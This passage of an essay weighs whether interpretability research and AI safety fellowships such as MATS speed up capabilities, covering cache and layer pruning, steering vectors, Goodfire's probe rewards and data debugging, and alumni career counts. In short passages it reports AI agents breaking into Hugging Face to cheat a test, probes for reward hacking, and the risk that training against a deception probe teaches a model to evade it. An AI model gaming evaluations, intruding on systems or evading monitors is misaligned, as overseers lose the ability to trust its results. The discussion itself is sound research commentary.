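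For Llama-3-8B, half of the key-value heads have to keep everything. At a million tokens, their share of the 137 GB is 68.7 GB. If the other half store 128 sink tokens and 256 recent ones, as they did during the training of the gates, they need

384 tokens × 65,536 bytes ≈ 0.025 GB

which is almost nothing. The cache shrinks by half. Adding the 16 GB of weights, which stay the same, total memory falls from about 153 GB to 85 GB, or by a factor of 1.8. The largest reduction that Xiao and colleagues measured in models of this type was 1.67, along with 1.5 times faster generation. On older models such as Llama-2-7B, where every attention head has its own keys and values, a quarter of the heads needed the full cache and the reduction reached 2.55. Newer models share keys and values among several heads, which has probably removed some of the same waste already.

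The DuoAttention paper also reports fitting 3.3 million tokens on one chip, 6.4 times as many as before. Most of that increase comes from storing each number in the cache in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the cache four times smaller and doesn't require knowing anything about retrieval heads.

Retrieval heads can also be used to improve a model rather than make it cheaper to run. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the retrieval score to find these heads and then optimizes them for long texts.

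### Deeper layers

Each layer of a transformer adds something to what it receives:

*x*⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = *x*⁽ˡ⁾ + *f*ₗ(*x*⁽ˡ⁾)

If *f*ₗ adds very little, the next layer would receive almost the same input without layer *l*. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested how many layers they could remove on this basis. They measured the angle between the activations before and after each block of layers, deleted the block with the smallest angle, and repaired the model with a little further training. The smallest angles were mostly in the deeper half of the model, but the last layer always changed the activations a lot and had to be kept.

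Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed. The limit was about 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the Qwen models of the time. Removing 32 of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers would save about 40% of its weights and cache, which follows from the layer count and doesn't need a server test to confirm.

However, removing more layers made the models steadily worse at predicting ordinary text, and any pruning at all lowered their scores on tests that involve reasoning, including one of school mathematics. Gromov and colleagues concluded that shallow layers probably store much of a model's knowledge and that deeper ones matter for reasoning. Developers now sell models largely on their ability to reason, so they have little use for this saving.

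Later work has explained the finding without making it more useful. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that calculations in the second half of a model barely build on one another, though nearly every layer still affects the next token. Deeper models seem to spread the same kind of calculation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds that models underuse their depth, across model sizes, training methods and tasks, but proposes no fix. Both results suggest that a better design could do the same work with fewer layers, but it would take more research to produce a cheaper model.

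### Weak neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. At each step, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They wanted to find out which activations matter enough to explain, as part of a case that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought.

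The weak activations differ from token to token, and the model has to compute an activation before anyone knows that it is weak, so the model can't simply run on 8% of its neurons. Each neuron in this kind of model has three lists of weights. The first two determine how strongly it fires, and the third determines what it then adds to the model's activations. Software that skipped the weak neurons would still have to fetch the first two lists for every neuron in the chosen experts. It could skip at most 92.2% of the third lists, or about 31% of those experts' weights, and fetching the remaining pieces from scattered places in memory is slow. A larger saving would require a way to predict the weak neurons in advance with little compute. Goodfire measured only the damage to the model's predictions, so the result suggests a saving in speed or memory but doesn't demonstrate one.

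The share of neurons kept also depends on which neurons are counted. The model sends every token through one shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In a follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18% of all active neurons once the shared expert is included. Across 23 open models, those without experts needed far more of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire had used and whether the result would hold for nonsense, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. These questions matter for efficiency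 too, because a company can't ship a shortcut that fails on unusual requests.

Training a model to be sparse from the start avoids part of the problem. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and has the model select a tiny fraction of them. As in any mixture of experts, the model makes this selection first, so it doesn't have to compute the other neurons. Schug reports gains in both efficiency and interpretability.

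### Where the findings came from

Ordinary machine learning groups did most of this work. StreamingLLM came from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia, with funding from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Amazon and the National Science Foundation. DuoAttention added researchers from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Edinburgh. Gromov and colleagues worked at Meta, the University of Maryland, Cisco, the AI company Zyphra and MIT, and one of them also worked at the investment firm Sequoia. None of these affiliations suggests a link to a safety training program. Goodfire is the most likely of the groups to employ program alumni, since it hires interpretability specialists, but its result is the only one of the four that has not yet led to a method for making models cheaper to run.

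Critics are right that knowledge of a model's internals makes models cheaper to run, and the learned sinks in released models are good evidence for this. But the companies that run models pay for every byte their chips fetch, so they have their own reasons to study model internals, and they have the staff to do it. The history of attention sinks shows how little these companies depended on the safety community. Before StreamingLLM appeared, researchers trying to store models with fewer bits had noticed that heads put unneeded attention on particular tokens, and Miller had proposed a fix. If Xiao, Tian and colleagues had never written their paper, somebody else would probably have found the sinks within a year or so.

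Safety research seems to have had a modest influence on these findings, though such influence is hard to measure. Gromov and colleagues say in a footnote that the "logit lens" strongly suggested their starting point, that activations change little from layer to layer. The logit lens turns a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next word, which shows how the prediction develops across layers. It comes from a 2020 post by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. The post appeared before most of the training programs existed, and Gromov and colleagues had other sources for the idea, including work on pruning networks that goes back to 1989. The retrieval-head paper also places itself in mechanistic interpretability, a field that safety researchers did much to build.

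Newcomers could do this research, which is a harder point for the programs' defenders to answer. Each of Gromov and colleagues' experiments ran on a single graphics chip, and someone who has built a transformer from scratch and worked with attention heads in a course such as ARENA has many of the skills needed to repeat them. If program graduates are mostly absent from efficiency research, that is probably because they choose other problems, and their choice could change with their employer. For example, Jasmine Shone worked on *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) in Anthropic's fellowship for new safety researchers. She and Dunlap studied neurons, as Goodfire did, but used them to detect harmful text and to find behaviors hidden in a model by later training, and did not try to make the model cheaper to run.

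## Steering and training models with interpretability tools

Some interpretability tools change a model's behavior directly, without the need to first turn a finding into a new architecture or serving software. The simplest is steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs. Researchers have since used the same tools in training, which makes the changes permanent. Goodfire, the company behind the neuron-pruning experiment, has built a product on these tools.

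### How steering works

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less. The developer collects some answers that flatter and some that don't, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector *v* is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = mean(*a* with the trait) − mean(*a* without the trait)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as grammar and subject matter, mostly cancels out. What remains points from plain answers toward flattering ones. While the model generates text, the software replaces each activation *a* at that layer with

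*a* + *αv*

The model flatters more when *α* is positive and less when it is negative. If two of the numbers in an activation average (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in plain ones, then *v* is (2, 0), and an *α* of −0.5 turns (3, 1) into (2, 1). The weights stay the same, so the developer can undo the steering by setting *α* to zero.

An influential version came out of a MATS project. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Nina Panickssery and colleagues computed *v* from pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the letter of the chosen answer. Adding the vector to Llama 2's chat models raised or lowered behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It had an effect beyond that of prompting or fine-tuning, and the models lost little general knowledge.

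Anthropic's persona vectors automate the procedure for personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the software needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It computes the difference in means and keeps the layer where adding the vector has the strongest effect. Developers can then monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to undo an accidental personality change from fine-tuning. Later work combined several traits by adding and subtracting their vectors.

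Persona vectors can also be used during training, in a method called preventative steering. To keep fine-tuning from making a model sycophantic, the developer steers the model toward sycophancy while it trains. Training changes the weights only as much as needed to fit the data, so if the added vector already makes the model flatter people, the flattering examples change the weights little. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the model should be about as sycophantic as it was before.

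### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering a finished model turned out to be less effective than prompting it. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. The difference in means was, however, among the best methods for detecting a concept. Most companies can write "don't flatter the user" into a prompt without access to activations or a search for the right layer, which limits how much steering alone can have added to capabilities.

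Inside training the comparison comes out differently. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, used direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler relative of RLHF. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Besides preventative steering, they tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the trait during training and drops it afterwards. They also tried filtering the trait out of the data. Their last method, reward shaping, subtracts a score for the trait from the reward *r*:

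*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

The score *s* can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a steering vector, and *λ* sets how strongly it counts.

In the first test, Bhalla and colleagues altered the data for 5% of the prompts to plant faults in Llama-3.1-8B, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a tendency to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of ordinary test questions. Steering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits substantially. Filtering single tokens worked less well on traits like cheerfulness, which affect a whole answer.

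The methods differed more clearly when tested on a real fault. Training on Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 preference pairs, made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently strengthened refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse harmless ones too. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from this test. Steering had only a weak effect until they applied it to the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones.

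Prompting therefore seems to be the better way to control a finished model, while tools that read activations have an advantage in controlling what a model learns. The evidence for that advantage comes mainly from one company's tests of its own methods. The advantage still matters for spillover, because developers create most of a model's commercial value during training.

### Intentional design

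Goodfire calls its program for training models with interpretability tools "intentional design". The company set it out in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which compares ordinary training to selective breeding and the new approach to genetic engineering. Developers today train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants to examine what each example would teach the model and decide which lessons to keep.

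The essay's example is a text in which a model does basic math while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's math and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. For each text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would make the text more likely. Goodfire splits this gradient among the features of a sparse autoencoder. In symbols, the share of feature *i* is

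share of *i* = average over tokens *t* of *f*ᵢ(*t*) × (*d*ᵢ · *g*(*t*))

Here *f*ᵢ(*t*) is how active the feature is at token *t*, *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient at that token. A feature gets a large share if the text activates it and the gradient points along its direction. Because each feature has a label in plain language, the result is a readable list of what the model would learn from the text. The pirate text affects features for math and pirate speech, but also one for encouraging language and one for transitional phrases that begin with "So".

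Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate speech and training finds another way to represent it. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, attributes this to the enormous number of directions available in a large model. A method has to change what the training rewards, so that training no longer pushes the model to learn the unwanted part. Preventative steering and reward shaping both do this. Goodfire writes that algorithms for choosing among the lessons exist, but the essay doesn't describe them.

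Goodfire expects better alignment, because a language model could check every update against written principles and discard the lessons that conflict with them. It also expects better sample efficiency, meaning that a model would learn more from each example. An expert's written comment contains far more information than a thumbs-up, but ordinary training discards most of it. If developers could turn a comment like "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" into a targeted change, they would need fewer examples.

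Goodfire presents sample efficiency as an advantage, and it would be a capability gain by any definition, but the essay gives no measurement of it. Goodfire concedes that a developer could fix the pirate problem by ordinary means, such as writing the same math solutions without pirate speech. It also says its current techniques suit relatively simple behaviors. The claim is best read as a forecast by people with a commercial interest in it, and later results only partly support it.

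Other Goodfire research comes closer to directly improving a model's abilities. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, the company can tell which weights a model uses to memorize facts and which it uses for general reasoning, and this made it possible to improve a model's performance.

### A probe as a reward

The first full demonstration of intentional design was an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check answers cheaply, as in math. But checking a long essay on legal history takes a strong model with web search, which gets expensive over thousands of essays. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that checking with probes.

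The starting model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. One probe finds factual claims in the model's long answers, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model can maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the probes' training data, using web search for the factual checks, so the expensive model was needed only once.

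The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its score by changing its own activations. It has to write text that the frozen copy represents as a good correction.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 points as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Points |
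|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

Only 10 points come from a change in the model that remains when the monitoring is off. The other 48 require the probes to run alongside the model, and the headline figure also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes can pick the best. Monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% even in the untrained model. The system caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations and mishandled 42% of those it caught. Gemini did both the labeling and the final grading, which may inflate the result, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

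The cost saving is more impressive. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring them with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The probes also worked better than Gemma's own ratings. Choosing the best of 256 corrections by having Gemma rate them from 1 to 10 did nearly 15 percentage points worse than choosing from the same 256 with the probes. Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of its corrections that its ratings didn't capture.

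The training hardly changed the model's general ability, as measured by ten standard tests. The model lost two points on MMLU and gained one on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It made as many factual claims per answer as the original, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. Fewer hallucinations are good for safety and make a better product, but these results don't suggest that the training made the model smarter.

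The method could also provide an inexpensive reward for any other quality that a model represents internally but that is expensive to check. Prasad and colleagues plan to try it on sycophancy, and on shortening a model's code and reasoning without loss of performance. Sycophancy is a standard safety concern, while shorter reasoning would mainly save money. Developers could presumably use the same code for both purposes.

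### Debugging the training data

Goodfire next looked for faults before training begins. It had started this work on a smaller scale in April 2026 with *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which used probes to find the examples that taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behavior significantly. The method can also find concerning behaviors that emerge during training.

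In June, Bhalla and colleagues went a step further and predicted such behaviors before training on the data. Their software runs a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every preference pair and groups features that tend to fire together into concepts. It also sorts the pairs by topic. For each topic and concept it then computes

Δ = (average of *u* within the topic) − (average of *u* in all other pairs)

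where *u* measures how much more the concept appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. The subtraction matters because preferred answers are often longer and so activate more features on every subject. A large positive Δ predicts that training will strengthen the concept in that context.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared the predictions with how the model changed. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation (an R² of 0.9) for concepts across the whole dataset. They explained 58% for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompts, partly because such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

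The search found lessons that nobody had intended to teach. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request because the user had framed it as fiction. Other pairs taught the model to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, or to supply links on sensitive topics, which were nearly always invented links. One group was fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* asks how anyone would think to write a test for that.

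These faults were easier to find than to fix. Of four narrow behaviors the researchers tried to suppress, only the invented links declined by a statistically reliable amount, and they did not return to their earlier level. The fish stories continued after the researchers removed the matching examples. An earlier stage of training had contained many more such examples, and other preference data probably reinforced what the model had learned from them.

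Goodfire's strongest claim is that, for refusals, training on the debugged data improves both safety and performance compared with the model before preference training. Most of the performance gain comes from the preference training itself, which raises test scores with or without Goodfire's tools. The tools let a developer keep much of that gain without accepting weaker safeguards. Ai2, the research institute that built Dolci, described the work in similar terms in September 2026. The spillover is indirect, in that a company can now use a dataset it would have rejected as unsafe.

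Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, also predict unintended behavior before training. They average a model's activations over the candidate data and inject the average into the model as it runs, which is close to steering with the dataset itself. Other groups would therefore probably have developed something like data debugging without Goodfire, though perhaps more slowly or at a smaller scale.

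### Whether training spoils the check

A separate objection is that a developer who trains on an interpretability tool may ruin it as a test. If training punishes a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. In its February essay, Goodfire agrees that simple versions have this problem but points to the hallucination work, where the probes still worked on the trained model. It also suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, for training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a final check. But it calls all such solutions hypothetical and admits that the tools may share assumptions and therefore blind spots. The problem did appear in Goodfire's own later work. When Bhalla and colleagues steered the preferred answers toward refusal during training, the refusal vector afterwards had less effect on the model.

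### From fellowship projects to a company

The February essay names four methods as inspiration, and at least two of them came from programs for new safety researchers. Preventative steering came from the persona vectors project in Anthropic's fellowship program. Gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain data to chosen parts of the network, came from a MATS team that Alex Turner supervised in 2024. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen concepts from a model's activations during training, probably also began in a MATS stream. Neel Nanda co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. The fourth method, patterning, seems to have a different origin.

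The hallucination work has a firmer connection than inspiration, because Prasad and colleagues trained and tested their system on prompts from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that invite long, factual answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) created the set for *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, to train probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando did this work in MATS with support from the philanthropic Long-Term Future Fund. Anthropic's fellowship supported Andy Arditi, and Nanda supervised the project and arranged additional funding.

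Obeso and colleagues wanted a system that warns when a model invents details, for uses such as medicine and law. On Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for a slower method that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They judged the probe not yet reliable enough for practical use because it found only about 70% of invented details when it wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. They released their data for others to build on. Within five months, Goodfire had used the prompts to train a model, and it thanks them in its paper for sharing an early version.

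This is the most direct path on record from trained newcomers to a commercial lab's training method, though how much difference it made is less clear. Goodfire used a different kind of probe and had Gemini produce new labels, so it mainly took the prompts from the fellows' project, along with a demonstration that probes can detect hallucinations in long texts. A company with access to language models could have written 20,000 prompts fairly quickly. The project probably saved Goodfire some weeks or months of work rather than making its result possible.

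Preventative steering may have mattered more, because it showed that a developer can stop a model from learning an unwanted trait by steering with that trait's vector. Bhalla and colleagues describe their methods as variants of that idea and several related ones. Ideas are harder to replace than datasets, though several groups were working on this one at the same time.

### Goodfire and OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that will examine its models from inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI offers them access to resources such as unfinished models, source code and training data, as each assessment requires.

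Goodfire's role differs from a typical auditor's. OpenAI gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire will send interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyze OpenAI's models. The findings will go primarily to OpenAI's researchers for safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Apollo, by comparison, will publish two reports with its own conclusions on whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

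OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

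It is hard to say whether debugging a frontier lab's training run counts as safety work. An engineer who finds out why a model learned to deceive its users has made it safer, but may also use the same access and tools to find out why it learned to code badly. OpenAI mentions only safety improvements in its statement, and there is no public evidence yet of what the arrangement has produced.

### Safety tool or product

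Goodfire argues in its defense that other companies are already racing toward superintelligence and that methods for aligning such systems need to advance quickly enough to be useful. The February essay acknowledges the fear in the safety community that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves. Goodfire says it isn't trying to bring that about, and that it aims to align models and to make scientific discoveries by studying specialized models in fields such as biology.

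Critics can reply that the same tools are for sale. Goodfire is building its data debugging into Silico, the platform it sells to model developers. It also lists a 2025 project with Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, that put probes into production to detect personal information. Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make a chatbot much more playful with a small loss of accuracy, and playfulness is a matter of taste that has little to do with safety.

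Many uses belong in both categories. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is gaming its evaluation instead of doing the task. It opens with an incident from July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on a test. Detecting such behavior is clearly safety work, but customers would also pay for it, because an agent that fakes its results is useless.

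RLHF is an example of safety research that also advanced capabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017, largely out of concern for safety, to train systems on goals that people can recognize but can't write down. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach and set off a commercial race. In a 2023 essay on the effects of this research, Christiano argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, and that holding RLHF back would mostly have delayed the progress and made it more sudden later. He may be right, but one would expect the method's inventor to conclude this, and there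 is no way to test it.

Goodfire's tools resemble RLHF in their purpose and in the stage of training where they apply, but their effects so far are much smaller. RLHF gave language models a mass market, whereas using probes as rewards made a 12-billion-parameter model somewhat more accurate and left its other abilities about the same. The comparison would be closer if the sample-efficiency claim proved true or if probes that take little compute made reinforcement learning practical for the many tasks that nobody can check automatically, and Goodfire is working toward both.

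The "Rocket–Interpretability Analogy", a 2024 post on LessWrong, gives a reason to be suspicious of the money behind such research. At its peak, the American space program received more than 4% of the federal budget. The post links this funding to the fact that landing a rocket on a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Interpretability may likewise have become so prominent in alignment because it helps AI companies find inefficiencies in their models, while researchers still think of it as pure safety work.

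Events since 2024 fit the analogy fairly well. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI considered paying billions for it. But a buyer's interest doesn't prove that the buyer wants more capable models. The Information reported that OpenAI held the talks while its staff were trying to explain security breaches, and a company in that position has both safety and commercial reasons to want to see inside its models.

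The analogy also works partly in the training programs' favor. If frontier labs want these tools badly enough to pay such prices, they will train or hire people to build them whether or not philanthropists fund fellowships. That reduces the harm attributable to the programs, but also the benefit, at least for the kind of interpretability that companies are eager to buy.

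## Where interpretability-trained people go to work

An AI company can benefit from a safety training program by hiring a graduate to make its models more capable, even if it never uses an interpretability finding or tool. MATS and one outside researcher have tried to count how often this happens, and their figures range from about 1% to about 10% of alumni. These figures combine interpretability trainees with people who studied other subjects, so any rate for interpretability alone is an inference.

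### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% described their work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. The remaining respondents, about a fifth, presumably include a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

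MATS first published a figure of 7%, or five people, and later corrected it to 1.4%, or one person in 72. Two of the five turned out not to have finished the program before the winter of 2023–24, which put them outside the scope of the survey. Two others had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. In the comments under the report, MATS also calculated that including the two late answers would give 3 in 74, or 4.1%. It considered this figure misleading because several other alumni had also answered late, and only those in capability work would be added.

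MATS published how the three people described their jobs. One wrote "Pretraining team at Anthropic". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and acquires most of its knowledge, so this is plainly capability work. Another wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is a mixture of safety and capability work. The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator for def/acc, or defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people. That hardly sounds like capability work, although the person ticked that box. Depending on how strictly one counts, 1, 2 or 3 of the 74 people were doing capability work.

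Even if the 72 respondents were a random sample, the sample is so small that one capability worker among them would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who have left AI safety have less reason to fill in a form from a safety charity and may not enjoy explaining the move. If one in ten of the 85 alumni who didn't answer was doing capability work, the share among all 157 would be about 6%.

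### Other counts

At around the same time, MATS gave a slightly higher figure in a discussion of its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, saying that 3.7% of surveyed alumni were in capability work. It did not say how many people had answered, but two in 54 and three in 81 both come to 3.7%, so this was probably another count of the same small group. MATS added that one alumnus had joined a capability team at a frontier lab and moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

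MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026. Ryan Kidd, who has helped run the program since 2022 and is now its chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of them had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and that about 98% were employed in some capacity. The 80% includes independent researchers who live on grants, so not all of these jobs are permanent in the usual sense. That leaves about 18%, or 80 people, who work outside AI safety. By MATS's own classification, the number in capability work can't be much higher than 80 and is probably well below it, because the group must include academics and others who don't work on frontier models.

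In March 2026, someone from MATS wrote that alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1. The writer referred to "our alumni" and was probably Kidd, since the discussion had turned to an argument Kidd had made earlier. If 80% of alumni work in safety, this ratio would put 10% in capabilities. That would be about 45 of the 446, and seven times the rate in the 2024 survey.

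According to the comment, the ratio came from "longitudinal" career data, which follow the same people over time. In 2024, MATS said it was researching where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information, and would share the results separately. The ratio may well come from that research, but it was given without a sample size, a date or a definition of a capability role, so nobody outside MATS can check it.

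The largest independent dataset is from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. He collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. Software extracted the data, and Clay judged by eye who counted. When readers said they were surprised by the high share, he replied that there had been no formal definition and that MATS had reported a similar figure. The dataset also includes current fellows, who work in AI safety almost by definition, and this raises the percentage.

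One reader asked how many of these people worked for frontier labs. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. This is slightly different from the number doing capability work, because it would include a lawyer at OpenAI but not an engineer who trains models at a smaller company.

ARENA's evidence is thinner. Its first round had only five full-time participants. About a year later, the organizers reported that all five had gone on to work they were excited about, including interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and internships at CHAI, a safety research center in Berkeley. Five people can't establish much, because even if one graduate in five went into capability work, a group of five would contain none about a third of the time. At the end of the second round, the median participant put their chance of a career in technical AI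 safety at over 70%, but that was a statement of intention. The organizers said they would change their minds if a later check found a nontrivial fraction of early participants in capability work, a sensible test that requires following the same people for several years.

The table converts the figures to the same unit.

| Count | People counted | In safety, per 100 | In capability work, per 100 |
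|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 78 | 1.4 |
| The same survey with two late answers | 74 | not reported | 4.1 |
| MATS comment, 2024 | not stated | not stated | 3.7 |
| Clay | 647 | about 80 | 4.5 (non-safety staff at frontier labs) |
| MATS ratio of 8 to 1, 2026 | not stated | 80 (Kidd's figure) | about 10 |
| ARENA's first round | 5 | 100 | 0 |

A later MATS survey doesn't fit in the table. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni responded, and MATS published results for 106 of them. Averaged over all the groups, 95% are counted as working for an AI safety organization and 81% as working for a frontier lab. Most people don't have two employers, so the categories must overlap heavily, and 81% is far above what any other count suggests. In an overview of the same project, MATS (2026) warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni and should serve only as an upper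 bound.

### Why the figures differ

Time is one likely reason. In early 2024, the most recent alumni in the survey had finished less than a year earlier, and nearly three in ten respondents were doing independent research, which is rarely permanent. One of them had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. A skeptic of ARENA's program argued in 2023 that what people do in the year after a course is a poor guide to where they will be two or three years later, because safety jobs are scarcer, less stable and often worse paid. Kidd acknowledges that training researchers has a high drop-out rate.

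The job market may have made this worse. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field was growing by about 25% a year while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. Safety organizations have money but complain that they can't find good enough people, and someone who falls just short of their standard may still be very attractive to an ordinary machine learning team.

The rise from 1.4 to 10 doesn't establish a trend, though. In 2024 the alumni classified themselves, whereas the 2026 ratio probably rests on MATS's classification, and two people can describe the same job differently. MATS confirmed that alumni on safety teams at frontier labs had generally chosen "alignment/control", and that some had also ticked capabilities. Clay had to work from LinkedIn, where a profile may give only the title "member of technical staff", which labs use for both safety researchers and pretraining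 engineers. Clay excluded only people explicitly on safety teams, so vague job titles push the 4.5% up.

Ten percent of the 218 MATS alumni in Clay's dataset would be about 22 people, and Clay found around 30 people at frontier labs outside safety teams. These two most recent figures are compatible if most of the 30 came from MATS, which is plausible because several of the other fellowships train people for policy or journalism.

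How to class safety staff at frontier labs matters more than any of this. About 35 people in the 2024 survey had jobs in alignment or control. If seven of them were reclassified as mainly improving products, the share in capability work would rise from 1.4% to 11%. This could include alumni who improve RLHF or debug a lab's training data, who would almost certainly tick "alignment". Kidd goes further and says that all safety work is fundamentally capabilities work, since people want a faster plane once they know it will land where they want to go. But counting every job as capability work would make the counts useless. Classing jobs by what they mainly achieve makes more sense, though it leaves many unclear cases that no survey has measured.

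Founders of startups are similarly hard to place. The person at the def/acc incubator ticked capabilities, but another alumnus, who was "co-founding for-profit AI safety company with a product", did not. People who change teams are harder still to place, because a survey records one moment. Someone can move from a safety team to a capability team at the same lab without changing job title, so a count based on public profiles could easily miss the move.

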